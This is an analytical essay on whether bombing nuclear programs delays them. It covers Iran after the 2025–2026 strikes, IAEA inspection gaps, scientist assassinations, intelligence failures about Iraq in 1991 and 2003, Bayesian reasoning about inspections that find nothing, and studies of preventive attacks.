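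Some of these figures conflict less than they seem to, because they measure different things. Gabbard's figure was for rebuilding the plants, while the intelligence agencies estimated the time to a first bomb. Iran might need years to rebuild Fordow and still be able to make a bomb in under a year, because with its stock of 60 percent enriched uranium it doesn't need Fordow. In the delay model, the stockpile gave the big plants years of slack.

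The intelligence estimate comes from a Reuters story of May 4, 2026, by Slattery, Landay and Banco, who cited three anonymous sources. The ranges in the table imply that the strikes set Iran back three to nine months. Other outlets reported the figures differently. Israel Hayom's *US intelligence assess Iran's nuclear timeline unchanged despite strikes on key sites* (2026) gave the setback itself as up to about a year. Iran Watch's short summary of the story put the timeline at nine months before the strikes and a year after, a setback of three months. Middle East Eye called the Pentagon's two-year setback double the Reuters figure, but this compares a setback with a total timeline. The full Reuters story is the best guide because it gives both ranges and the number of sources for each.

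Slattery and colleagues attribute the lack of change during the 2026 war partly to the American choice of targets and partly to a shortage of nuclear targets still worth bombing. Eric Brewer, who once led US intelligence assessments of Iran's nuclear program, told them that the uranium was probably too deep for American munitions to reach. US officials considered sending troops into the Isfahan tunnels to take it.

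Albright's institute thinks the intelligence agencies underestimate the damage. *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reports the institute's finding that strikes had destroyed at least six sites connected with nuclear weapons development. The institute's estimate includes the risk that the bomb would fail, while the agencies' published figure gives only the time to build one. If Iran could assemble a bomb in a year, but with only a one-in-three chance that it would work, the agencies' estimate of a year and the institute's judgment that the odds were low would both be correct. But Iran has enough uranium for about ten attempts. A government that mainly wanted to deter an attack might also settle for an unreliable bomb, because its enemies could not be sure it would fail.

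### What inspectors can no longer see

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, and agreed to let inspectors see it. They planned to go on June 13, but Israel began bombing that day and the inspectors never went.

By the end of June the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety, and on July 2 Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume. UN sanctions on Iran came back into force later that month. Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement in November, on the day the IAEA's board asked for regular reports on the country's uranium stock.

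After the 2025 bombing, Iran let inspectors into nearly all the undamaged facilities but none of the bombed ones. The IAEA stopped its checks again when war broke out in February 2026. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr nuclear power plant in the quarter before the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting. The agency aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, but it has not checked Iran's for a year and a half.

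In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know the new plant's exact location, its status or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the Isfahan tunnels. Iran says it came under attack, but the agency has not been able to confirm this.

The uranium's location is also uncertain. Albright's institute thinks between 265 and 287 kilograms of the 60 percent material may be at Isfahan and up to 80 kilograms at Fordow, with the rest at Natanz. Most of it is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, so Iran could move it without large vehicles. US intelligence agencies reportedly believe Iranians can still reach the Isfahan stock through a narrow opening. The IAEA has noted regular traffic at a tunnel entrance there, and the Arms Control Association's *Trump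 Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) suggests that the agency fears Iran is moving uranium to the new plant.

However, Grossi told the UN Security Council on October 27, 2026 that since June 2025 his agency had "not identified any activity to repair or reconstruct" the damaged facilities, according to the Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). This is fairly good evidence about the bombed buildings, because satellites can photograph them. Even there, some activity is hard to interpret. The Institute for Science and International Security's *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Site* (2026) reported that satellite images in January 2026 showed a new roof on a building at Isfahan. The roof could be the start of a repair, or it could hide workers salvaging equipment.

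Grossi's statement is much weaker evidence about the program as a whole. Satellite images don't show the inside of tunnels, and a state that expects another raid has little reason to rebuild where its enemies have already bombed. Iraq left Osirak in ruins and worked on enrichment elsewhere, and inspectors saw nothing wrong for years.

An obvious place for Iran to rebuild is the centrifuge assembly site it began digging near Natanz after the 2020 explosion, under a peak known as Pickaxe Mountain. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso think the site may be even deeper than Fordow, and its halls look large enough for an enrichment plant too. Neither attacker visibly hit the site in June 2025, and construction continued afterward. In August 2026 Ynet reported that the complex was probably not yet operating and that President Trump had repeatedly threatened to bomb it but had not done so.

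The IAEA had already lost track of parts of Iran's program before the bombing. Iran had cut back inspections in February 2021, and the IAEA had not visited its centrifuge workshops since then. Iran had also stopped giving early notice of new facilities, so it could plan the Isfahan plant without telling anyone. But until the strikes, inspectors had access to the operating enrichment plants and knew almost exactly how much uranium Iran had enriched to 60 percent.

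### What killing scientists removes

A bomb killed the physicist Masoud Ali-Mohammadi in Tehran in January 2010. That November, attackers on motorcycles attached bombs to two cars, killing Majid Shahriari and wounding Fereydoon Abbasi, who later headed Iran's atomic energy organization. Gunmen shot Darioush Rezaeinejad in July 2011, and in January 2012 another car bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, who worked at Natanz. In November 2020, an ambush near Tehran killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who led Iran's nuclear weapons effort in the early 2000s. Iran blamed Israel for the killings.

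In June 2025 Israel openly killed scientists. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that Israel killed more than two dozen military commanders and nuclear scientists. Abbasi was among them.

The earlier killings did not visibly slow enrichment. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew almost tenfold between 2008 and 2013, when the first four men died. A large program has many people who can run centrifuges, and it can train more.

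Weapon design is more vulnerable because fewer people know how to do it. US intelligence agencies think Iran stopped work on a warhead in 2003, so those with practical experience are getting older. Albright told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed." Kenneth Pollack, who had defended the results of the Osirak raid, told NPR that nuclear knowledge was too widespread in Iran for Israel to eliminate. Both can be right, because younger scientists can read their predecessors' reports but may still have to repeat experiments that the scientists who were killed had already got right. Repeating them takes time and may give foreign intelligence something to detect. Killing scientists does not remove the uranium or the government's reasons for wanting a bomb.

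Assassinations can also lead the targeted country to restrict inspections. The enrichment law that Iran's parliament passed after Fakhrizadeh's death also required the government to curtail inspections if sanctions remained. Iran did so in February 2021. Parliament was already considering such a law before the assassination, which probably sped up the law rather than caused it.

### The June memorandum

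The United States and Iran agreed on an initial ceasefire in April 2026, and on June 17 their presidents signed a memorandum to end the war. Iran repeated its commitment never to acquire nuclear weapons, and both sides agreed that Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium inside the country under IAEA supervision, according to the Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026). The United States committed to ending its sanctions. The memorandum left enrichment and other nuclear questions to a final deal, which the two sides had 60 days to negotiate.

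Dilution would make Iran's enriched uranium much harder to use in a bomb, which the bombing had not done. To bring 440.9 kilograms from 60 percent down to 4 percent, Iran would have to mix it with about 7.5 tonnes of natural uranium. To make a bomb after that, it would have to repeat most of the work of enriching from 4 percent to 60, which would take far more than 100 centrifuges.

The ceasefire broke down within two weeks. The United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the Strait of Hormuz and retaliated, and it was still carrying out strikes in late July. US intelligence analysts thought the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). The 60 days ran out on August 17 without a deal.

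In November, Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while Trump was threatening its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). That month, Trump said the United States did not need a deal. On December 5, Araghchi said diplomacy was still possible if Washington was serious, and called the memorandum an "available basis" for negotiations, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). The strait was still closed, and as far as anyone knew, the uranium had not been diluted.

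### More time, less warning

Albright makes the strongest case that the strikes worked. Iran International quotes him calling the military campaign "very successful" from a technical point of view and saying the old centrifuge program "no longer exists." Iran has apparently stopped enriching, so its stockpile is no longer growing. Rebuilding would require imported equipment that sanctions now make harder to get. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio says the strikes on Iran's air defenses have left it less able to protect its nuclear sites if it rushes for a bomb.

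But another strike can stop such a rush only if someone notices it in time. Before June 2025, inspectors would probably have noticed within about a month if Iran had taken its 60 percent uranium to make a bomb. If the bomb took three to six months, other governments would have had two to five months to respond. A bomb would now take nine months to a year, but nobody is checking the uranium. Governments would have the same two to five months if foreign intelligence services took seven months to notice, and more time if they noticed sooner. The strikes therefore reduced the warning time only if those services would take longer than seven months.

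Israel and the United States have a decent chance of noticing that soon. They watch the Isfahan tunnels closely, and Israel knew enough about Iran's scientists to kill many of them within days. Their chances are much lower if Iran has already moved some of the uranium to a place they don't know about. A few dozen kilograms would be enough for one bomb, and a hall with 100 centrifuges would be far harder to find than Natanz was.

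The strikes may also have made Iran more likely to want a bomb. In *Managing the Dangers of Iran's Remaining Nuclear Capabilities*, Bunn argues that the war will leave a weaker but more hard-line government that is "more determined than ever" to build one, and that it may have ruined the chances of an effective nuclear deal for years. Ali Khamenei had publicly declared nuclear weapons forbidden. Many people doubted how firm this ban was, but the attackers killed him and gave his successors a strong reason to drop it. Iran still agreed to dilute its uranium after months of war, which suggests that it remained willing to bargain. It might have agreed to this without a war, since American and Iranian negotiators had met two days before the bombing began.

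Nobody has reported an Iranian bomb in the year and a half since the first strikes, which is longer than US intelligence thought Iran would need to build one. Iran may have tried and run into difficulties, it may be holding back for fear of another attack, or it may never have decided to build a bomb. If it never decided to, the strikes prevented nothing in that period, and they made it harder for other governments to tell if Iran later decides to build one.

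## Intelligence errors about Iraq in 1991 and 2003

Israel and the United States knew where Iran's working enrichment plants were, and roughly how much uranium it had, before they bombed it in 2025. The coalition that bombed Iraq in 1991 knew much less, and its target list left out most of Iraq's nuclear program. In 2003 the United States and Britain made the opposite mistake and invaded Iraq to remove weapons programs that had ended years earlier. The first error helped cause the second, because American analysts who had badly underestimated Iraq did not want to do so again.

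### Bombing the known sites

In November 1990, three months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. They had not detected a coordinated program, according to the *Case Study* of Iraq by the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush set up in 2004. Western governments knew that Iraq was seeking centrifuge technology in Europe but thought the effort was still at an early stage, according to *Early Western Assessments*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists. They had missed Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment program, which was further along. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, which Davis and Kay wrote after the first inspections, put Iraq 18 to 30 months from having enough material for a bomb.

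On January 16, 1991, the eve of the air campaign, the coalition's target list had two nuclear sites, the Tuwaitha research center and a uranium mine at Al Qaim. By the end of the war six weeks later, it had eight. The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) rated five of these as destroyed, two as damaged and one as still working, so the destruction of Iraq's nuclear program looked nearly complete. By October, inspectors had found 21 nuclear sites, 16 of which they classed as main facilities.

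The coalition had hit some of the other sites without knowing what they were. It bombed Ash Sharqat, where Iraq was building its second electromagnetic enrichment plant, as a suspected missile factory. It added Al Atheer, the center for weapon design, to the target list only in the last days of the war. It never attacked Furat, another nuclear site, because planners took it for an ordinary industrial plant, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991).

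Iraq also moved nuclear fuel and important machinery out of its known sites, sometimes only as far as a nearby field. This helps explain why so much survived the bombing. The Iraq Survey Group later found that bombs had hit nearly all the key nuclear facilities and largely destroyed many of them. But Iraq still had much of its equipment, most of its documents and nearly all of its scientists.

During the 1991 war, analysts judged that the coalition had destroyed 16 of 21 known nuclear, biological and chemical sites, but the GAO later pointed out that the list was incomplete. After the war, inspectors found some 150,000 chemical munitions. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile missile launchers, more than twice as many as Iraq was thought to own, but investigators could not confirm that any had been destroyed. Many of the targets were probably decoys or trucks.

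The bombing stopped Iraq's crash program to build a bomb from its reactor fuel and kept the enrichment plant at Tarmiya from starting up properly. If the war had ended with the bombing, Iraq could have begun rebuilding at places the coalition still did not know about.

### What the inspectors found

In April 1991 the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare its weapons programs and give them up. It put the IAEA in charge of the nuclear part and created a special commission, UNSCOM, for the rest. Hussein Kamil, the head of Iraq's military industries, had his staff gather incriminating equipment and documents and move them from place to place. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) listed centrifuge-making machine tools that Iraqis had stripped from buildings before inspectors arrived.

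By early summer, inspectors had enough evidence of enrichment to confront Iraq, which admitted to a large program but concealed much of its centrifuge work. That September they found conclusive proof that Iraq was developing a nuclear warhead for a missile. Iraq withheld other information until Kamil defected to Jordan in 1995, then turned over many more documents and largely declared its centrifuge program.

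Inspectors uncovered and dismantled most of Iraq's nuclear program, according to the Washington Institute. They blew up the main buildings at Al Atheer and had the highly enriched uranium shipped out of the country. Bombing could not have removed the uranium. Before the 1991 war, the IAEA had visited only the buildings that Iraq declared. Afterward, its inspectors could go almost anywhere, take documents and come back if an answer looked wrong.

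However, Iraq accepted these inspections only because it had lost a war and wanted the UN to lift economic sanctions. The inspections were therefore partly a result of the military campaign. They ended in 1998, after Saddam stopped inspectors from doing their work.

### The aluminum tubes

For several years after 1991, American agencies were reasonably careful in their judgments of Iraq's nuclear program. In 1997 they estimated that Iraq, with some foreign help, would need five to seven years to make enough material for a weapon, and they had no firm evidence that it had started. As late as December 2000, they saw no major steps toward reviving the program.

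In March 2001, U.S. intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength aluminum alloy, and they obtained samples from a shipment bound for Iraq. The CIA concluded that the tubes were most likely for centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, thought they were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely to be the bodies of 81-millimeter rockets. Iraq had declared such rockets to inspectors in 1996, and their tubes had exactly the same dimensions and alloy.

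The government's centrifuge experts thought the tubes were probably for rockets. But the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which specialized in conventional weapons, advised that they would be a poor choice for rockets and were probably not meant for them. The CIA became more confident after this advice and rejected the centrifuge experts' view. It stressed to senior officials that everyone agreed the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges, which was true but did not show that Iraq planned to use them that way.

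In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a joint National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq. Most of them judged with "moderate confidence" that Iraq was restoring its nuclear program and would probably have a weapon by the end of the decade, though not before 2007 to 2009. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. The Department of Energy rejected the argument that Iraq's aluminum tubes were meant for uranium centrifuges, but still believed the program was being revived because Iraq was also buying magnets and balancing machines and seemed to be reassembling its nuclear scientists. These signs were also ambiguous, and some of the reports about magnets linked them to Iraq's missile program.

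### Curveball and the uranium from Niger

The evidence that Iraq had biological weapons was even weaker. Almost all the agencies' information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological laboratories came from one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up. Defense Department officials failed to vet him, and CIA analysts relied on him too heavily because his account fitted what they already believed.

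Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the American case to the UN Security Council in February 2003. Serious doubts about Curveball had emerged inside the agencies by then, but no one told Powell, who was trying to remove questionable material from his speech. He also used information from a second informant, whom officials had discredited almost a year earlier.

President George W. Bush received short articles on Iraq's weapons in his daily intelligence briefing. The WMD Commission found that a steady series of these articles could look like mounting confirmation even when they all relied on the same source.

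Most agencies gave little weight to the claim about uranium, though it later became famous. A foreign intelligence service had reported that Niger planned to send Iraq up to 500 tons of yellowcake, a concentrate made from uranium ore. The October estimate included the report but left it out of its main conclusions. Several months later, the agencies found that the report was based on forged documents and withdrew it.

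Britain's official inquiry under Lord Butler, however, which reported in 2004, considered Britain's claim that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa well founded, because Britain had other intelligence about a visit by Iraqi officials to Niger in 1999. But seeking uranium ore is a much earlier step than enriching it. Butler also found that the judgments in the British government's public dossier on Iraq went to the outer limits of the available intelligence. British analysts had been more cautious than the CIA about the aluminum tubes and had noted that nothing definitely tied them to a nuclear program.

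### Concealment as evidence

The WMD Commission considered it sensible to suspect Iraq, because Saddam had used chemical weapons, hidden a nuclear program and obstructed inspectors for years. It criticized analysts for letting that suspicion become a presumption, so that they in effect demanded proof that Iraq did *not* have the weapons. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a likely "cover story". When the agencies could find little information about a program, the CIA attributed this partly to Iraq's skill at hiding one. Almost no evidence could have changed the minds of analysts who reasoned this way.

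Much of this went back to 1991. The National Intelligence Council, which coordinates the agencies' estimates, wrote that analysts in 2002 worried that they "may again be facing a surprise similar to the one in 1991." RFE/RL reported that Silberman also traced the error to assumptions from the Gulf War and a shortage of newer information.

The political scientist Robert Jervis is more forgiving than the commission. In a 2006 article, he argued that the agencies' central belief was wrong but plausible, since the truth about Saddam's behavior seemed less likely at the time. He thought better methods would have made the analysts less certain but probably would not have led them to the opposite conclusion. *Why Intelligence Fails*, a Shepherd Express review of his later book, quotes his view that people's "expectations and needs" strongly influenced what they saw in the evidence. Jervis's argument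 is persuasive for October 2002, when no inspectors had been in Iraq for almost four years, but less so for March 2003, after they had been back for months.

The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the agencies' judgments. But AFIO (2014), an association of former intelligence officers, points out that the White House had limited the commission to examining the agencies, not the officials who used their work. Rovner (2012), a political scientist, blames policy pressure for turning the agencies' worst-case scenarios into much firmer claims. The CIA had settled on its view of the tubes in 2001, well before the campaign for war, so pressure probably did not create the basic error, but it could explain why officials described uncertain findings so confidently.

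### What was there

Inspectors returned in November 2002. The IAEA examined the tubes and agreed that they were probably for rockets. On March 7, 2003, its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that after 218 inspections at 141 sites, inspectors had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear program. Hans Blix, who led the chemical and biological inspections, had found no weapons either, but he warned that Iraq still had not accounted for some of its old stocks. The invasion began on March 20.

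The Iraq Survey Group, with more than 1,200 experts, was then able to search the whole country. It found that Iraq had not tried to rebuild its capacity to make nuclear weapons after 1991, and judged that Iraq had done no work on weapon design since that year. Charles Duelfer, who led the final stage of the search, concluded that Saddam "was further away in 2003 than he was in 1991" from a nuclear bomb (Salon, 2004). The group found no substantial stocks of chemical weapons and no stocks of biological weapons.

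The tubes were for rockets, not centrifuges. Iraqi engineers had asked for unusually precise tubes because their rockets were inaccurate and they feared being blamed by a demanding boss. They did not have time to find the cause of the inaccuracy, so they tightened the specifications. Jafar, who had run Iraq's enrichment program before 1991, said that making centrifuges from these tubes would have been impractical. Some details remained odd, such as Iraq also accepting lower-quality tubes from its own factories, but the investigators attributed them mainly to bureaucratic inefficiency and fear.

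According to RFE/RL, Duelfer thought Saddam would probably have restarted his weapons programs if the UN had lifted sanctions, although he found no formal written plan to do so. American agencies were right that Saddam was still interested in such weapons, but they mistook this interest for an active program.

### Why Saddam did not clear himself

Iraq appeared to be hiding weapons partly because it could not prove what had happened to them. In the summer of 1991, it had secretly destroyed many of its chemical and biological weapons without inspectors present and without keeping proper records. Only a handful of Saddam's closest advisers knew about some of his decisions to destroy weapons or end programs, so even senior Iraqis could not have told the whole truth.

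Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq's leaders also had little reason to believe honesty would help them. Further denial would keep the sanctions in place, but each new admission would show that Iraq had lied before and probably wouldn't end the sanctions either. The US made this worse in 1997, when Secretary of State Madeleine Albright said that sanctions should not end merely because Iraq had met its obligations on weapons.

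Saddam's government also did not fully control its own response. Braut-Hegghammer found in Iraqi records that officials disagreed about what to disclose. Saddam could not be sure that his subordinates were carrying out his orders or telling him the truth. Inspectors and foreign analysts tended to interpret Iraq's behavior as one leader's plan of deception, but some of it was the result of confusion.

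A more familiar explanation is that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran. He believed that chemical weapons had saved Iraq from defeat in the 1980s, and he told his American captors that he would have met the Iranian threat by any means necessary, according to the Sun Journal. Fear of Iran may have made him reluctant to look weak. But Iraq officially denied having such weapons, which would be hard to reconcile with a bluff, and Braut-Hegghammer's account explains Iraq's behavior without assuming that Saddam was bluffing.

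### How much should finding nothing change your mind?

Suppose an analyst believes there is a 50 percent chance that a country has a hidden weapons program. Inspectors then search and find nothing. How far the analyst should lower that estimate depends on how often inspectors would miss a real program.

Suppose 50 of 100 such countries have programs. If inspectors miss a hidden program 80 percent of the time, they will find nothing in 40 of the countries with programs and in all 50 of those without. Of the 90 countries where they found nothing, 40 have programs, so the analyst's belief should fall only from 50 to 44 percent. If inspectors miss a program just 20 percent of the time, they will find nothing in only 10 of the countries with programs, and the belief should fall to 10 out of 60, or 17 percent. This calculation uses Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating beliefs in light of evidence.

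| Chance that a program escapes inspectors | Belief after they find nothing, starting at 50% | Belief after they find nothing, starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 44% | 88% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 20% | 17% | 64% |

An analyst who starts out nearly certain that a country is guilty will still be fairly suspicious after a good inspection finds nothing, even if they reason correctly. But in this example, finding nothing should never make the analyst *more* suspicious, because an innocent country always passes.

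In the 1980s the chance of escaping detection was close to 100 percent, and American analysts concluded that Iraq was good at hiding things. But the inspections of 2002–03 were far more intrusive, and inspectors even visited sites that American intelligence had picked out, as The Nation's *Bush Threw Us a ‘Curveball’* emphasizes. Finding nothing there was especially informative because it showed that specific tips were wrong, which should also have reduced confidence in their sources.

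Repeated inspections that find nothing can provide more evidence than a single one that a weapons program does not exist. If a program has an 80 percent chance of escaping each of five independent inspections, it has only a 33 percent chance of escaping them all. An analyst who initially thought it 50 percent likely that the program existed should lower that estimate to about 25 percent after all five find nothing. In practice, inspections are rarely independent. A plant at an unknown location would escape every visit to the known ones, so the hundredth clean visit may add very little evidence. A government trying to judge whether a rival was secretly training a powerful AI model would face the same problem.

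The same method shows why Iraq's obstruction misled people. Suppose a guilty government would obstruct inspectors 90 percent of the time, and an analyst thinks an innocent one would do so only 20 percent of the time. If the analyst starts out 50 percent confident that Iraq is guilty, seeing obstruction should raise that confidence to 82 percent. But if an innocent government in Iraq's position would obstruct 70 percent of the time, it should rise to only 56 percent. Braut-Hegghammer's work suggests that the 70 percent figure was closer to the truth, but in 2002 hardly anyone outside Iraq had reason to think so.

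### Can attacking on weak evidence be rational?

A fairly low chance of a program might justify war if the weapon would be dangerous enough, but the decision can still depend on how often inspectors are expected to miss programs. Suppose that an Iraqi bomb would do 100 units of harm, and that a war certain to prevent it would do 30. War is then worthwhile if the chance of a bomb is above 30 percent. Suppose also that everyone agrees a program would lead to a bomb and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that one exists, and that inspectors then find nothing. Someone who expects inspectors to miss 80 percent of programs would still see a 44 percent chance of a bomb and favor war, while someone who expects them to miss 20 percent would see a 17 percent chance and oppose it.

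In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) develop this idea into a general theory of preventive war. If a government could see exactly what its rival was doing, it could deter the rival from arming, without a war, by threatening to attack as soon as arming began. But a rival that can arm in secret may be tempted to finish a weapon before anyone can react. Because the government knows this, it may attack without conclusive evidence, and the country it attacks may not have been arming at all.

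In a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, Debs and Monteiro apply the theory to Iraq and argue that the main American motive was to prevent a suspected nuclear program. On this view, the invasion rested on a factual mistake but was not necessarily irrational. After the suspected weapons were not found, Bush defended the invasion in similar terms, saying that Saddam might have passed weapons or knowledge to terrorists and that after September 11 this was "a risk we could not afford to take," according to PBS (2004).

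Many scholars doubt that uncertainty explains the 2003 war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into a school that emphasizes security and one that thinks the United States mainly wanted to preserve and extend its dominance. If the second school is right, better intelligence might not have prevented the invasion.

Another objection is that American leaders were not uncertain enough. Schub's *Are You Certain?* argues that leaders often overstate the precision of their information, especially when they exclude their diplomats from judging it, and that this false certainty can make war more likely. This fits Iraq fairly well. The intelligence agencies had only moderate confidence that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program, and the State Department's analysts doubted it, but leaders spoke in public as though the matter was settled. David Lake, whom Debs and Monteiro were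 answering, likewise thinks the war shows that theories of war need to take more account of how people actually reason.

The harm may also have been smaller than Bush implied. Intelligence officials judged that Saddam was unlikely to use such weapons against the United States or give them to terrorists unless it invaded Iraq, according to Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012), which summarizes an argument by Paul Pillar, a former senior intelligence officer. If they were right, the invasion made either more likely, at least until Saddam fell.

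The most serious problem with the simple calculation is that it compares war only with doing nothing. *Hedging for Better Bets* presents a model in which a government unsure of a rival's goals does better with limited containment than with preventive war, because containment makes it harder for a hostile rival to pass as a friendly one. In March 2003 the United States could have let the inspections continue. Its own agencies estimated that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before 2007, so a few more months would have carried little nuclear risk and could have produced much better evidence. Keeping an invasion force in the region was expensive, and Saddam might have stopped cooperating if it had left, but these drawbacks were very small compared with those of the war.

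### What the invasion cost

In late 2002 the White House budget director estimated that a war with Iraq might cost $50 billion to $60 billion. By 2023 the United States had spent about $1.8 trillion on its wars in Iraq and Syria, according to the Costs of War project at Brown University. The project estimated that violence had directly killed between 280,000 and 315,000 people in Iraq since the invasion, many of them civilians. About 4,500 American troops died there.

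The intelligence error did not directly cause all of this. Much of the killing came during the insurgency and civil war after the invasion, and better planning for the occupation might have prevented some of it. But anyone deciding whether to attack has to include such risks in the expected harm. If the war in the earlier example had done 120 units of harm instead of 30, it would have been a mistake even if Iraq had been certain to build a bomb.

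The invasion removed a ruler who would probably have wanted nuclear weapons again, but it could not delay Iraq's nuclear program, which no longer existed.

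## How often attacks delayed or accelerated programs

The political scientists Fuhrmann and Kreps collected every attack they could find on a nuclear program since 1941, a project they started in 2007 after Israel's raid on Syria. They wanted to get beyond single examples, since supporters of striking weapons programs can cite Syria and opponents can cite Iraq.

### Sixteen attacks on four programs

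They defined an attack as a state's use of force against facilities related to a nuclear weapons program, to delay a bomb. By 2011 they had found 16 such attacks between 1942 and 2007. Four were against Germany's supply of heavy water in Norway, and seven were Iraqi raids on two unfinished Iranian power reactors at Bushehr. Four were against Iraq: Iran's raid in 1980, Israel's in 1981, and American attacks in 1991 and 1993. The last was Israel's raid on Syria in 2007.

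Only the two Israeli raids, on Iraq and Syria, took place in peacetime. Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that both caused delays, though modest ones because neither target was close to a bomb. They credited the raid on Syria with undoing about six years of progress. The raid on Iraq also pushed the country toward enrichment, which its engineers had not mastered. Countries took an average of 14 years from starting a centrifuge program to finishing a full-scale plant, and only seven of the 18 that tried succeeded.

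They also doubted that France would have stopped Iraq from cheating at Osirak, because France had knowingly helped Israel build its own bomb. Reiter cites France's signature of the Non-Proliferation Treaty as one sign that it was committed to stopping Iraq, but France did not join the treaty until 1992. His other evidence, such as France's refusal to sell Iraq a gas-graphite reactor, is better.

The wartime attacks achieved less. The gliders carrying British commandos to Norway in 1942 crashed. Iraq began bombing Bushehr in 1984 but did no serious damage until November 1987. In 1991 the United States did not know about Iraq's centrifuge center at Rashdiya, so it never bombed it.

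The Iraqi raids on Bushehr are an awkward case to include because they may not have been meant to delay a bomb. Fuhrmann himself describes them as part of a broader campaign against economic and industrial targets. Without them, the dataset has nine attacks.

### Early strikes and the law

Fuhrmann and Kreps noted that strikes worked best when the target was still far from building a bomb, which is also when they are hardest to justify legally. Iraq and Syria each depended on a single reactor because their programs were young. An attacker who waits for an imminent threat has a better claim to self-defense, but by then the target may have several plants, a stockpile and experienced staff.

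The 2025 strikes on Iran fit this pattern. US intelligence estimated that they delayed a much more advanced program by only months, and some lawyers still called them preventive.

But striking early gains little if the rest of the program is years behind, so the attacker has to know how far along the program is. Intelligence agencies have often been wrong about this. *Preventive War and Its Alternatives* (Reiter, 2006) notes that in July 1949 the CIA did not expect a Soviet bomb until mid-1951, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. The day before China's first test in 1964, the CIA expected it in six to eight months.

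Governments' reactions to these attacks have not followed the law closely. The UN Security Council condemned Israel's raid on Osirak in 1981. When Iraq bombed Bushehr a few years later, Iran's complaints got little response, while Iraqi diplomats kept campaigning against Israel over Osirak. When the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991, it relied on a Security Council resolution that allowed "all necessary means" to get Iraq out of Kuwait, but it did not explain how the bombing served that purpose. After the 2007 raid, Syria did not ask for a Security Council meeting, probably because it was hiding a reactor, and few other governments protested.

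The treaty rules are also narrow. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions restricts attacks on nuclear power stations when the attacks could release dangerous radiation. The restriction does not cover enrichment plants or research reactors, and neither Israel nor the United States has ratified the protocol.

The prospect of international condemnation does not seem to deter attackers much. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) analyzed attacks that states had made or seriously considered up to 2000, and found that states would accept substantial harmful consequences if they thought a rival's bomb was a serious enough threat. But Fuhrmann reports that fear of condemnation was one reason India decided not to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta.

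### Reiter's more skeptical record

Reiter's 2006 study also covers chemical and biological weapons, and it finds limited strikes "generally ineffective." He gives two main reasons. Attackers have often hit programs that were unlikely to produce weapons anyway, such as Germany's in the Second World War. They have also acted on weak evidence, as in 1998, when the United States fired missiles at a factory in Sudan that it suspected of making chemical weapons.

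The second reason is that targets learn from earlier attacks. Iraq scattered and hid its program after 1981. In 1991 the coalition made nearly 1,000 air and missile attacks on Iraqi nuclear, biological and chemical facilities and mostly hit what it aimed at, but the US General Accounting Office found that the goal of eliminating these capabilities "was not even approximated."

The Osirak raid also showed other governments why they should hide their nuclear facilities. In 1993 the US Air Force opposed bombing North Korea's nuclear program because the program might have had important parts that American intelligence did not know about. Even if the raid delayed Iraq's program, counting the delay from each attack separately misses this effect on other countries.

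Reiter accepts that overthrowing a government can end its weapons program, as the defeat of Germany and Japan did in 1945, but he thinks the costs are too high to make it an attractive policy. On limited strikes, he is closer to Fuhrmann and Kreps than his conclusion suggests. They agree that the attacks of 1991 missed much of Iraq's program, and disagree mainly about Osirak. Reiter was also writing before the raid on Syria, which is the best case against his view.

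### Does the stage of the program matter?

In her 2011 brief for the Belfer Center, Braut-Hegghammer expected attacks to backfire most against advanced programs and least against those just beginning. Attacking a state that is still working toward producing its own bomb material could either delay or accelerate its program, because rebuilding becomes harder but its leaders have a new reason to want a deterrent. She gave Iran as an example of an advanced program, since it had the technology but its leaders seemed not to have agreed to build a bomb.

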